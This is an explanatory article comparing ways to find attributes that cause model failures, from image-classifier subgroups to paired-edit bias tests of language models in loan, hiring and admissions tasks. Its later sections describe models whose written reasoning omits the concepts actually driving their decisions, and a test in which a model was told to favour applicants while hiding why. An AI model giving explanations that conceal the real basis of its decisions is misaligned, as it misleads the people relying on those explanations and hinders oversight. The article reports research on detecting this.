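# Finding combinations of attributes that jointly cause severe model failures, compared with finding single biased concepts

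## Attributes, subgroups and failures

A machine-learning model can be right most of the time and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of input. An image classifier that recognises animals may do badly on animals in snow. A language model that screens loan applications may change its decision because of a single sentence. Researchers try to find such weak spots and describe them in words that people can act on, for image classifiers, image generators, language models and models that use tables of data. Some methods look for one property of the input that shifts the model's behaviour, while others look for several properties that cause a severe failure only when they occur together. The two searches can produce different results for the same model, which matters to whoever has to repair it.

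### What an average hides

Suppose that a city tests a classifier on 10,000 street photographs, each of which contains a bicycle. The classifier finds the bicycle in 9,400 of them, an accuracy of 94%. The example is invented, and so is this breakdown by light and weather:

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 7,200 | 260 | 96.4% |
| Night, dry | 1,800 | 180 | 90% |
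| Day, rain | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| Night, rain | 200 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 94% |

On rainy nights the classifier misses three bicycles in five. The overall figure gives almost no sign of this, for a simple arithmetical reason. Overall accuracy is the average of the four rows, weighted by each row's share of the photographs:

0.72 × 96.4% + 0.18 × 90% + 0.08 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 94%

Photographs of rainy nights have a weight of 0.02. If the classifier missed the bicycle in all 200 of them, overall accuracy would still be 93.2%.

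An *attribute* is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "night" or "rain". Datasets often have no recorded attributes, so researchers run an automatic labelling model that attaches words, called *tags*, to each photograph. These tags can be wrong. A *combination*, or conjunction, is two or more attributes in the same input. A *subgroup*, or slice, is all the photographs with a given attribute or combination, and its *support* is the number of photographs in it or their share of the dataset.

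Subgroups can overlap, unlike the rows of the table. The "night" subgroup includes both dry and rainy nights, so it has a support of 2,000, with 300 errors and an accuracy of 85%. "Rain" has a support of 1,000 and an accuracy of 84%. The combination of "night" and "rain" has a support of only 200.

*Severity* measures how far accuracy on a subgroup falls below the average, whatever the subgroup's size. It is 9 percentage points for night, 10 for rain and 54 for the two together. A *failure mode* is a subgroup on which accuracy falls below the relevant average by at least a chosen amount. The number of failure modes depends on this threshold. The bicycle classifier has one here at a threshold of 30 points and three at 8 points. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) mostly set the threshold at 30 points in *PRIME*, a method for extracting failure modes from image classifiers. They also required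 a minimum support of 30 images in one dataset and 100 in several others, because an accuracy measured on a few images is unreliable.

### Spurious correlation and the Waterbirds dataset

A common cause of such failures is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds for most of the training examples but that a model shouldn't rely on. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. The background is either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird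 on land.

A rule that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training pictures and wrong on every exception. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it penalises a model little for using that rule. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training a standard image network after one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average on test pictures and 6.7% on the worst of the four groups of bird and background, close to what the background rule would score. With longer training, the network fitted every training picture, including the exceptions, but on new pictures it scored 97.3% on average and only 60.0% on the worst group.

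The 97.3% average depends on how the groups are weighted. The researchers balanced the backgrounds in the test set to measure the rare groups properly, then weighted the results by the groups' uneven proportions in the training set. If they had weighted the four groups equally, a model with 60% accuracy on one group could not have averaged more than 90%.

The same problem occurs in text datasets. In MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" appear in contradictions far more often than they should because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. A language model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

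The definition of a spurious correlation is less settled than the example suggests. In statistics, it is a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers use that definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, generalises to new data, would be used by a person, or causes social harm. Whether a correlation counts as spurious therefore depends on the model's purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be a distraction. The survey uses "shortcut" only for a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, which can exist in the data without a model using it.

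Two more image datasets are used very often in this field. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities, with each photograph labelled for 40 facial attributes. Living17, from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), contains photographs in 17 broad classes of living thing, such as "ape" and "bear", and each class combines four narrower classes from the large ImageNet collection.

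In most searches, a waterbird on land involves only one attribute, the land background, because "waterbird" is the correct label and each class is searched separately. Searching separately makes sense because the same attribute can help one class and hurt another, as a water background does here. It also means that a subgroup's accuracy is compared with the average for its class. A Waterbirds classifier that Rezaei and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 87.41% on landbirds and 33.00% on waterbirds, so a subgroup at 60% would be a steep drop in the first class and a marked improvement in the second. Studying two attributes at once requires a different benchmark. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses UrbanCars, in which both the scene and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are correlated with the type of car.

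Good repairs exist once developers know that the background is the problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to lower the error of its worst group instead of its average error, and with strong limits on overfitting it reached 84.6% accuracy on that group. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, passed 90% with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in the training data. But these repairs require a named attribute, which developers often have to find first. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subsets that the training labels did not distinguish. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also reports that the failures that matter in the clinic do not always correspond to the information developers have about their images.

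### One attribute or several

One approach is to search for *biased concepts*, which are single attributes whose presence systematically changes a model's outputs or errors. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) treats an attribute as a bias of a class if the classifier often gets pictures with that attribute wrong. Its method finds "man" for blond people in CelebA and "bamboo" for waterbirds.

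The alternative is to look for attributes that must occur together for a severe failure. Rezaei and colleagues favor this over the approach of Kim's group because a combination of tags, such as those describing a black ape hanging from a branch, sometimes marks a much harder subgroup than any one of the tags does. Under either approach, the search can be tag-first, naming attributes and then forming subgroups, or cluster-first, grouping the errors and then describing the groups.

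For the bicycle classifier, a search over single attributes finds night and rain, each with an accuracy drop of about 10 points, and ranks rain as slightly worse. That ranking is misleading because rain lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points during the day, from 96.4% to 95%. Nearly all of rain's apparent effect comes from the 200 photographs taken in rain at night. A search for combinations with a drop of at least 30 points finds only those 200 photographs.

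Night accounts for 300 of the 600 errors and the combination of night and rain for 120, so the combination is not necessarily the better finding. A team that looked only at rainy nights would miss the 180 errors on dry nights. The two findings also lead to different repairs. A team that knows only that the model fails at night might collect 1,000 more night photographs for training, of which only about 100 would show rain if the weather matched the test set. If the team knew about the combination, it would take photographs on rainy nights instead.

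Suppose the general collection would raise accuracy on dry nights from 90% to 96% and change nothing else, removing 108 errors, while the wet-evening collection would raise accuracy on rainy nights from 40% to 90%, removing 100. Overall accuracy would be about 95% either way, so it gives little reason to prefer one. The choice depends on how serious it is to miss a bicycle, and on whether a city would rather have slightly fewer errors overall or a classifier that is not mostly wrong in any condition.

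### Bias as a shift and bias as unfairness

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" descriptively, rather than as the accusation it is in ordinary speech, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute. In one test, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 played a loan officer. The researchers varied a sentence about the applicant's religion and kept the financial details the same. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. The test measures a shift in decisions, not accuracy, so it does not need to establish which applicants deserved a loan.

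Most people would call that particular shift improper. Other shifts are what the user wants. A lender, for example, would want a model's decisions to change with an applicant's income. Many shifts have nothing to do with justice. Nobody is wronged when a classifier mistakes a gull in front of bamboo for a landbird, but the mistake is a good reason to distrust the classifier on new pictures. In Kim and colleagues' CelebA example, where the classifier does badly on blond men, both unfairness and unreliability are concerns. A search can establish that a biased concept exists and how large its effect is, but whether the effect is unfair is a further judgement that depends on the task and the people it affects.

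### Association and intervention

The bicycle table shows only associations. The classifier does badly on photographs from rainy nights, but those photographs may differ from the rest in other ways too. Perhaps the riders wear dark raincoats, or most of the pictures come from one camera with a dirty lens. Collecting more rainy-night photographs from other cameras would then do little good. To find out whether rain affects the classifier, one has to add rain to a photograph, leave everything else as it was and see whether the answer changes. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that sorting existing photographs can show that accuracy *is different* for men and women in a given dataset, while changing one attribute at a time can show that gender *affects* accuracy.

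Varying attributes separately can change the diagnosis of a failure. An earlier study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women, which suggested training on more pictures of them. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, noticed that skin colour was correlated with hair length in the test photographs, which were portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. The researchers therefore generated synthetic faces in which they could vary the attributes separately, and tested two gender classifiers on them. The experiment pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, rather than gender and skin colour, which suggests a different set of training pictures.

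An image generator that lengthens the hair in such an experiment may also change something else, so Balakrishnan and colleagues had people annotate the generated faces to correct for this. Demographic differences sometimes remain after intervention. Liang and colleagues applied a similar method to three systems that judge whether two photographs show the same person, and found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones.

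Waterbirds' makers chose the backgrounds themselves, so a gap in accuracy between gulls on water and gulls on land is close to an experimental result. A gap between blond men and blond women in CelebA is weaker evidence of a cause, because the two groups' photographs also differ in make-up, hairstyle and much else. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports tests that place objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, and concludes that image classifiers rely mainly on the object but still get some help from a fitting scene.

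Fully testing whether two attributes jointly cause a failure requires four versions of each input. For darkness and rain, these are the same scene on a dry day, a dry night, a rainy day and a rainy night. Adding rain only to the night photograph would show the effect of rain at night, but not whether rain has the same effect by day. Balakrishnan and colleagues built grids of this kind for faces, varying hair length along one axis and skin tone along the other.

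## Finding single concepts that image classifiers mishandle

To test whether rain causes an image classifier to fail, someone must first suspect rain, and the list of possible causes is endless. One way to narrow it is to look for what the classifier's mistakes have in common. Bias-to-Text, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, describes these shared features in ordinary words. Its steps are easy to follow, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

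### From mistakes to keywords

Bias-to-Text works through one class at a time. For example, a captioning model writes a short sentence about each waterbird picture that the classifier got wrong. A second program then picks up to 20 keywords from the captions. If many of the missed waterbirds are in front of trees, "forest" will probably be one of the keywords.

"Bird" will probably be there too, because captions of bird pictures mention birds whether or not the classifier was right. To filter out such words, Kim's group uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One of CLIP's two neural networks converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, so that a picture's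 embedding would point in a similar direction to its own text's embedding and away from those of other texts. The cosine of the angle between a phrase's embedding and a picture's embedding then measures how well the phrase fits the picture.

For each keyword *a*, Bias-to-Text computes

score(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong) − sim(*a*, correct)

where sim is the keyword's average cosine similarity to the pictures of the class that the classifier got wrong, or to those it got right. "Bird" fits both groups about equally well, so its score is close to zero. "Bamboo forest" scored 3.61 for waterbirds and "bamboo" scored 2.85. (Two cosines cannot differ by more than 2, so the published scores must be on a larger scale, presumably hundredths.)

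A high score for "bamboo" means that bamboo is associated with mistakes on waterbirds, presumably because the classifier has learned that bamboo is a sign of a landbird. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their keywords are technically the opposite of the biased concept. For example, the keyword for blond people in CelebA is "man" because the classifier associates blond hair with women.

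The procedure takes little compute. Captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation pictures took about half an hour on one graphics card, and computing the scores took 33 seconds.

### How well the keywords hold up

Besides "man" and "bamboo", Bias-to-Text found "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" and "water" for landbirds, all of which match known biases. The main keywords did not depend on the captioning model. All five that Kim's group tried led to "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", although only one led to "rainforest".

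The group also compared each keyword's score with a measure of how well the classifier did on the matching waterbird pictures, and found a correlation of −0.95. The measure is an AUROC, or area under a curve. "Bamboo", which scored 2.85, had an AUROC of 0.29. This means that if you pick one waterbird picture that the classifier got right and one that it got wrong, CLIP rates the correctly classified one as more similar to "bamboo" 29% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. It does not mean that the classifier was 29% accurate. The score and the AUROC both summarise the same CLIP similarities, one by comparing averages and the other by comparing ranks, so they were almost certain to agree, and their agreement does not show that CLIP recognised bamboo correctly.

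Plain accuracy is a better check. The paper's appendix lists it for 20 keywords per class, and the score tracks it much more loosely. The correlation between score and accuracy is about −0.57 for landbirds and only −0.06 for waterbirds. Small subgroups probably explain part of the weak waterbird result. Two of the waterbird keywords, "area" and "great bird", have an accuracy of exactly 0%, which suggests a handful of pictures each, and without them the waterbird correlation is about −0.4. Still, the score ranks keywords only roughly. Among blond people, where average accuracy is 86.0%, "man" has the highest score (1.22) and an accuracy of 38.2%, while "player" scores only 0.42 but has an even lower accuracy of 27.8%.

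The most useful results are the failures nobody had planted. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that the classifier tends to label an ant on a flower as a bee. The effect is modest, with accuracy of 30.0% for ants overall and 20.9% for those with the keyword "flower". Other single keywords marked far more severe failures. Accuracy on horizontal bars, the gymnastic kind, was 70.8% overall but 9.5% with the keyword "playground", where the classifier tends to predict a swing. For stethoscopes, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 24.4% with the keyword "baby", as the classifier mistook them for pacifiers. A search for severe failures therefore doesn't always need combinations of attributes.

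The classifier in the ImageNet tests was a version of CLIP, so models of the same family both made the mistakes and scored the explanations. Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in ImageNet's labels. For example, the keyword "bee" for the class "fly" led to pictures of bees that annotators had labelled as flies.

Good keywords should also help with repairs. Sagawa's method of training for the worst group needs to know which group each picture belongs to, so Kim's group had CLIP assign the pictures to groups using the keywords. They then trained new classifiers:

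| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Worst-group, groups from keywords | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Worst-group, true groups | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The keywords did as well as the true group labels, since the slight difference is within the variation between runs. This doesn't show that every keyword was right, because adding the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" left the worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 90.0%. The researchers also helped by sorting the Waterbirds keywords into "land" and "water" groups, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset would have to work out from the keywords.

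The approach extends to image generators, which do not classify images and so have no misclassified images to examine. Kim's group captioned all the pictures that Stable Diffusion produced for a prompt and looked for keywords naming attributes that the prompt had not mentioned. For nurses, these included "women" and "stethoscope".

### What a score for one keyword leaves out

The score combines two things that developers may want to know separately, the severity of a failure and the number of pictures it affects. Suppose that CLIP were perfect, with a similarity of 1 when an attribute is in the picture and 0 when it is not. An attribute's score would then be its share of the wrong answers minus its share of the right ones. With support as a share of the dataset, that simplifies to

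score = (support × severity) ÷ (overall error rate × overall accuracy)

For the bicycle classifier with 94% accuracy, night has a support of 0.20 and a severity of 0.09, which gives a score of 0.32. Rain scores 0.18. Rainy nights have a severity of 0.54 but a support of only 0.02, so they score 0.19, far below night. Adding "rainy night" to the list of keywords would not be enough to rank the worst failure first.

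The score can also stay high after a successful repair, because the formula gives a higher score when the overall error rate is lower. "Forest" scored 2.27 for waterbirds under ordinary training and still scored 1.97 after training aimed at the worst-performing group.

Bias-to-Text allows keywords of up to three words, which can look like combinations, but it treats "bamboo forest" as one piece of text with one similarity score. It does not require separate attributes to be present together, or check whether dropping a word would make the subgroup easier. In the landbird list, "species in flight" has an accuracy of 44.4%, compared with 93.4% for "species" and 62.5% for "flight", but its score of −0.92 is among the lowest on the list. This is probably not a real combination, since "species" does not describe any particular attribute of a bird and 44.4% could come from 4 correct answers out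 of 9. The method has no step for checking this, unlike the tag search of Rezaei and colleagues, which keeps only minimal combinations.

Another weakness is that Bias-to-Text relies on captioning a classifier's mistakes, and a classifier cannot make mistakes on young men, for example, if the dataset contains none. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. When 5% of the pictures were exceptions, the top keywords were correctly "man" for the young and "woman" for the old. With no exceptions, gender disappeared from the top three, and the keywords for young people became "glasses", "long day" and "day of work".

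Seo's group avoids the problem by looking for the attribute that carries the most information about the class in the training data. They found "woman" and "man" at every level of exceptions. However, their calculation doesn't run the classifier, so it finds a correlation that a classifier could learn, whether or not one has. *CUBIC* (2025) doesn't need the classifier's mistakes either, but it does examine the classifier. It measures how far a concept shifts the embedding of a general label, one that fits every picture in the dataset, in the direction that changes the classifier's decision.

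Another limit is that an attribute the captioning model never mentions cannot become a keyword. On chest X-rays, Kim and colleagues' captioning model wrote about a "broken nose". *LADDER* (2024), a later method that also describes failures in language, reports especially large improvements on medical images. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions every picture, not only the misclassified ones, with a newer multimodal language model, and merges words with the same meaning, such as "television" and "TV", before it looks for associations.

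None of this establishes a cause. Blond "players" may be hard for the classifier because most of them are men, because of their hair, or because photographers take pictures of athletes from farther away. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) go further by having an AI agent test its hypotheses on new or edited pictures. In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. It then generated test pictures, found that the detector gave the highest scores to those with a child interacting with the bear, and revised its explanation.

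### Looking inside the classifier

Unlike Bias-to-Text, which treats the classifier as a black box, some methods use its *activations*, the numbers that its internal layers compute for each picture. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) introduced an early one in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. They assembled 170 concepts, such as snow, stripes and blurriness, and found the direction in which each concept shifts the activations. For a misclassified picture, the method looks for a few concepts that would correct the answer if added to or removed from the activations.

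To test the method, they trained 20 classifiers, each with one planted flaw. For example, every dog in one training set was in snow. On average, the method ranked the planted concept in its top three for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 2% for random guesses. In a classifier of skin conditions, dark skin was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores for 23 of 24 mistakes on dark-skinned patients with allergic contact dermatitis. The training data had 259 pictures of that condition on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. The main drawback is that somebody has to think of each concept and collect examples of it beforehand.

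Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, do away with the bank by extracting concepts from the activations themselves. They take the pictures that the classifier assigns to a class, cut them into patches and record the activations for each patch in a table *A*. They then look for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers in them, whose product comes close to the original:

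*A* ≈ *U W*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch. For Waterbirds, the method uses ten concepts per class. The concepts have no names at this stage, but a person can look at the patches where a concept is strongest and see, for example, that they all show open water.

The next step is to find out which concepts are behind the mistakes. For each misclassified picture, the method changes the activations *a* in the direction that most quickly reduces the classifier's error *L*:

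*a*′ = *a* − *d* ∇*L*

The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction of the step, and *d* sets its size. The classifier's weights do not change. The method then breaks *a*′ down into the same concepts and compares the result with the original breakdown.

On Waterbirds, the step usually adds the concept for sea when the classifier has missed a waterbird and removes it when the classifier has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird. The concept for the bird's own features changes much less. This makes sense if the classifier relies on backgrounds, because a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird but its picture lacks the sea.

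A concept's bias score is the average of two rates. The first is how often the step adds the concept to missed members of the class, minus how often it removes it from them. The second is how often the step removes the concept from pictures wrongly assigned to the class, minus how often it adds it to them. If the step added "sea" to 70% of missed waterbirds and removed it from 60% of pictures mistaken for waterbirds, with no opposite changes, the score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept above 0.55. They chose that threshold partly by checking it against the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, so CelebA is the fairer test, since they reused the Waterbirds settings there.

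They then removed the flagged concepts from the activations of new pictures, without retraining, and measured accuracy on the worst group. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The third dataset contains handwritten digits, where each digit usually has its own colour.

| Dataset | Nothing removed | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
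| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the classifier was using those concepts, because removing them is an intervention, while a keyword's score is only an association. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. The CelebA result is less certain because the random control varied by about 18 points either way, a range that overlaps with the improvement. On the digits, removing the flagged concepts hurt performance, though less than removing random ones did. The researchers suspect that colour and shape are too entangled in the activations to remove one without damaging the other.

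The method can also produce false positives. In digit classifiers trained on data without a colour bias, it still flagged between one and two concepts on average, and removing them lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group.

The two approaches can report the same bias under different classes. On Waterbirds, automatic labels for the flagged concepts included "bamboo" under *landbird*, the class it counts towards, while Bias-to-Text lists it under *waterbird*, the class where it causes errors. The results differ more on CelebA. Bias-to-Text gives "man" for blond people, but the flagged concept for that class seems to be the length or shape of hair, and the flagged concepts in general correlate only weakly with gender. Small patches may be unable to capture something as spread out as gender, or the classifier may really be using hair, as in the face experiments by Balakrishnan's group.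 *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) offers another way to find such biases without annotations, by searching for concepts that rarely occur with a class but have a high weight in the network's decision. It found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds.

For developers who can retrain the classifier, training for the worst group is a better repair than removing concepts. It reaches about 90% on Waterbirds, although with a larger network than the one Vitry and colleagues used. The gradient probe is more useful for a classifier that nobody can retrain, provided it makes enough mistakes to analyse.

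Like Bias-to-Text, the gradient probe scores each concept separately. One step may add several concepts to the same picture, but the score does not show which of them appeared together. The removal test took out about four concepts at once on Waterbirds, so the 18-point gain could come mostly from one of them or depend on several. The test also did not check whether the classifier then relied more on another shortcut.

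## Finding single concepts that sway a language model's decisions

Bias-to-Text starts from a classifier's mistakes, so it needs a correct answer for every input. An experiment that changes one detail of an application, like the loan test that varied the applicant's religion, needs only the model's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues automated these experiments, including the choice of details to change.

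### Proposing concepts and rewriting inputs

The loan task uses 2,500 synthetic applications, each a short text giving the applicant's job, income, credit score and reason for borrowing. An embedding model sorts the applications into ten clusters, and the pipeline takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and lists concepts that might influence a biased evaluator, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the writing. o3 has no access to the tested model's decisions, so it can't choose concepts to fit them. But the pipeline never tests for a bias that o3 doesn't list.

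For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for strengthening it and another for removing or reversing it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows each instruction to rewrite every application, producing a pair of versions. For tone, one version is formal and the other casual. GPT-5.2 reads up to 100 pairs per concept and rates from 1 to 5 how cleanly each pair isolates the concept. A concept is kept if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. On the loan task, o3 proposed 256 concepts, of which 65 were duplicates and 39 failed the quality check, leaving 152.

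The model under test decides on both versions of an application, writing out its reasoning before each decision.

### Comparing the paired decisions

If the model approves both versions, or rejects both, the pair gives no evidence that the concept matters. The informative cases are the *discordant pairs*, where the model approves one version and rejects the other. A concept with no effect should produce about as many discordant pairs in one direction as in the other. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split departs from even. If *b* pairs go one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

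χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Here is an invented example, in which a model judges 1,000 applications with and without a certain sentence:

| | Approved without it | Rejected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 600 | 35 |
| Rejected with the sentence | 15 | 350 |

The sentence raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points, from 61.5% to 63.5%. There are 50 discordant pairs, and the statistic is (20 − 1)² ÷ 50 = 7.22. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the sentence had no effect, is about 0.7%.

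A p-value of 0.7% would be fairly convincing if the pipeline tested only one concept, but it tests dozens. At the usual threshold of 5%, about one in twenty concepts with no effect would pass by chance. The pipeline therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of concepts tested. It tested 84 concepts for Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, so a concept needed a p-value below about 0.06%. A split of 38 to 12 would meet that threshold, but 35 to 15 would not.

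To save money, the pipeline starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages. Checking the results at every stage gives luck more chances, so the threshold for stopping early has to be stricter. The pipeline uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule from clinical trials:

threshold = 2(1 − Φ(*z* ÷ √*t*))

Here *t* is the fraction of applications used so far, *z* is the number of standard errors a concept would need at the end, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 84 concepts, *z* is about 3.43. Halfway through, testing can stop for a concept and count it as a confirmed finding only if its p-value is below about one in a million.

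Under a second rule, the pipeline simulates the remaining data once a concept has 25 discordant pairs, and drops the concept if it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules cut the cost of the whole study from an estimated $7,500 to about $5,000.

### Reasoning that leaves the concept out

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for *unverbalized biases*, concepts that shift a model's decisions without appearing as a reason in its written reasoning. An experiment described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gave grounds to expect such biases. Reordering the answer options often swayed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their explanations never mentioned the order.

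The pipeline uses GPT-5-mini to check twice whether the model's reasoning gives the concept as a reason for its decision. It first drops any concept that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to unedited applications. It later applies the same limit to the discordant pairs, because the concept may have changed the decision there. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as giving it as a reason.

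This filter removes far more concepts than the significance test does. Of the 152 loan concepts, it removed 68 at the first check and 59 at the second because Claude Sonnet 4 openly used them in its reasoning. Only 3 of the remaining 25 reached significance.

Filtering out concepts that the model's reasoning discusses also removes the largest effects. In the hiring task, giving a candidate an address in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points. Proficient English raised the rate by 21.5 points in another test. The pipeline discarded both concepts because the reasoning discussed them. A developer who wants to know what sways a model, whether or not its reasoning mentions it, would need to turn the filter off.

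The filter can also make a model look less biased if its responses often mention the concepts being tested. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its responses to unedited applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok had no unverbalized biases on that task, but race may still have affected its decisions.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes a method that cuts the reasoning for each version of a paired input into ten segments and makes the model answer after each one. Comparing the answers shows where a gap between the two versions opens or closes, and the method doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions. Reasoning removed some gaps and created others.

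### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 1,500 university applications and the 2,500 loan applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 points and an average of 3.4. These are six of them:

| Model | Task | Version favoured | Effect, in points | Reasoning gives it as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
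| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The count of 52 overstates the number of distinct concepts, though, because o3 often proposed the same one in several wordings. For example, gender appears four times in Claude Sonnet 4's hiring results.

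The religion result is statistically strong, with a p-value of about one in a million. That p-value and the 3.7-point effect imply that the decision differed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, favouring the minority religion in about 220 and the majority religion in about 130. The published 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.4 to 7.0 points. Across the study, 17 of the 52 biases have intervals that include zero, which is odd because all 52 passed a much stricter test. The likely explanation is that the formula for the intervals ignores the pairing and treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants. An interval that used the pairing would run from about 2 to 5 points for religion.

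The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report are probably a little high, though they call them lower bounds because strict thresholds hide borderline biases. A concept is more likely to pass a strict threshold, or to have its testing stopped early, when chance has exaggerated its effect. The strict thresholds are a good reason to think they missed some biases, but they don't make the reported effects too small.

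To test the pipeline on planted biases, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The pipeline caught 34 of 40 such biases, always with the right direction. It also correctly set aside all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly. It found natural biases less reliably. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards minority ethnicity only twice.

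### Other models and other questions

All seven models date from 2025. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested hiring decisions by 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They changed only the candidate's name and asked for a one-word answer with no written reasoning. To test race, they used 24,024 pairs per model. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Where its decisions differed within a pair, it favoured the white-sounding name 953 times and the other name 443 times. None of the later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and several favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

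Two models appear in both studies, and the second study found smaller effects for them. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 points in the hiring task of Arcuschin's group, but by only 0.4 points in the test by Gao and colleagues, which was not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 2.9 points in the first study but showed no gender gap in the second. The jobs, prompts and use of reasoning all differed, so neither result refutes the other. But an effect measured with one prompt is not a fixed property of the model. Neither Gao and colleagues' study nor the next one tested religion or loans.

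The direction of a bias can also change with the question. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them older, by asking them to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average, whether it was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

### What else a rewrite changes

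A paired edit isolates a concept's effect only if nothing else changes. The quality check removed 42% of the concepts for failing this condition, including almost two-thirds of those for hiring. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini shortened résumés by cutting accomplishments and made candidates seem younger by cutting years of experience. The pipeline therefore did not measure whether age affects hiring decisions.

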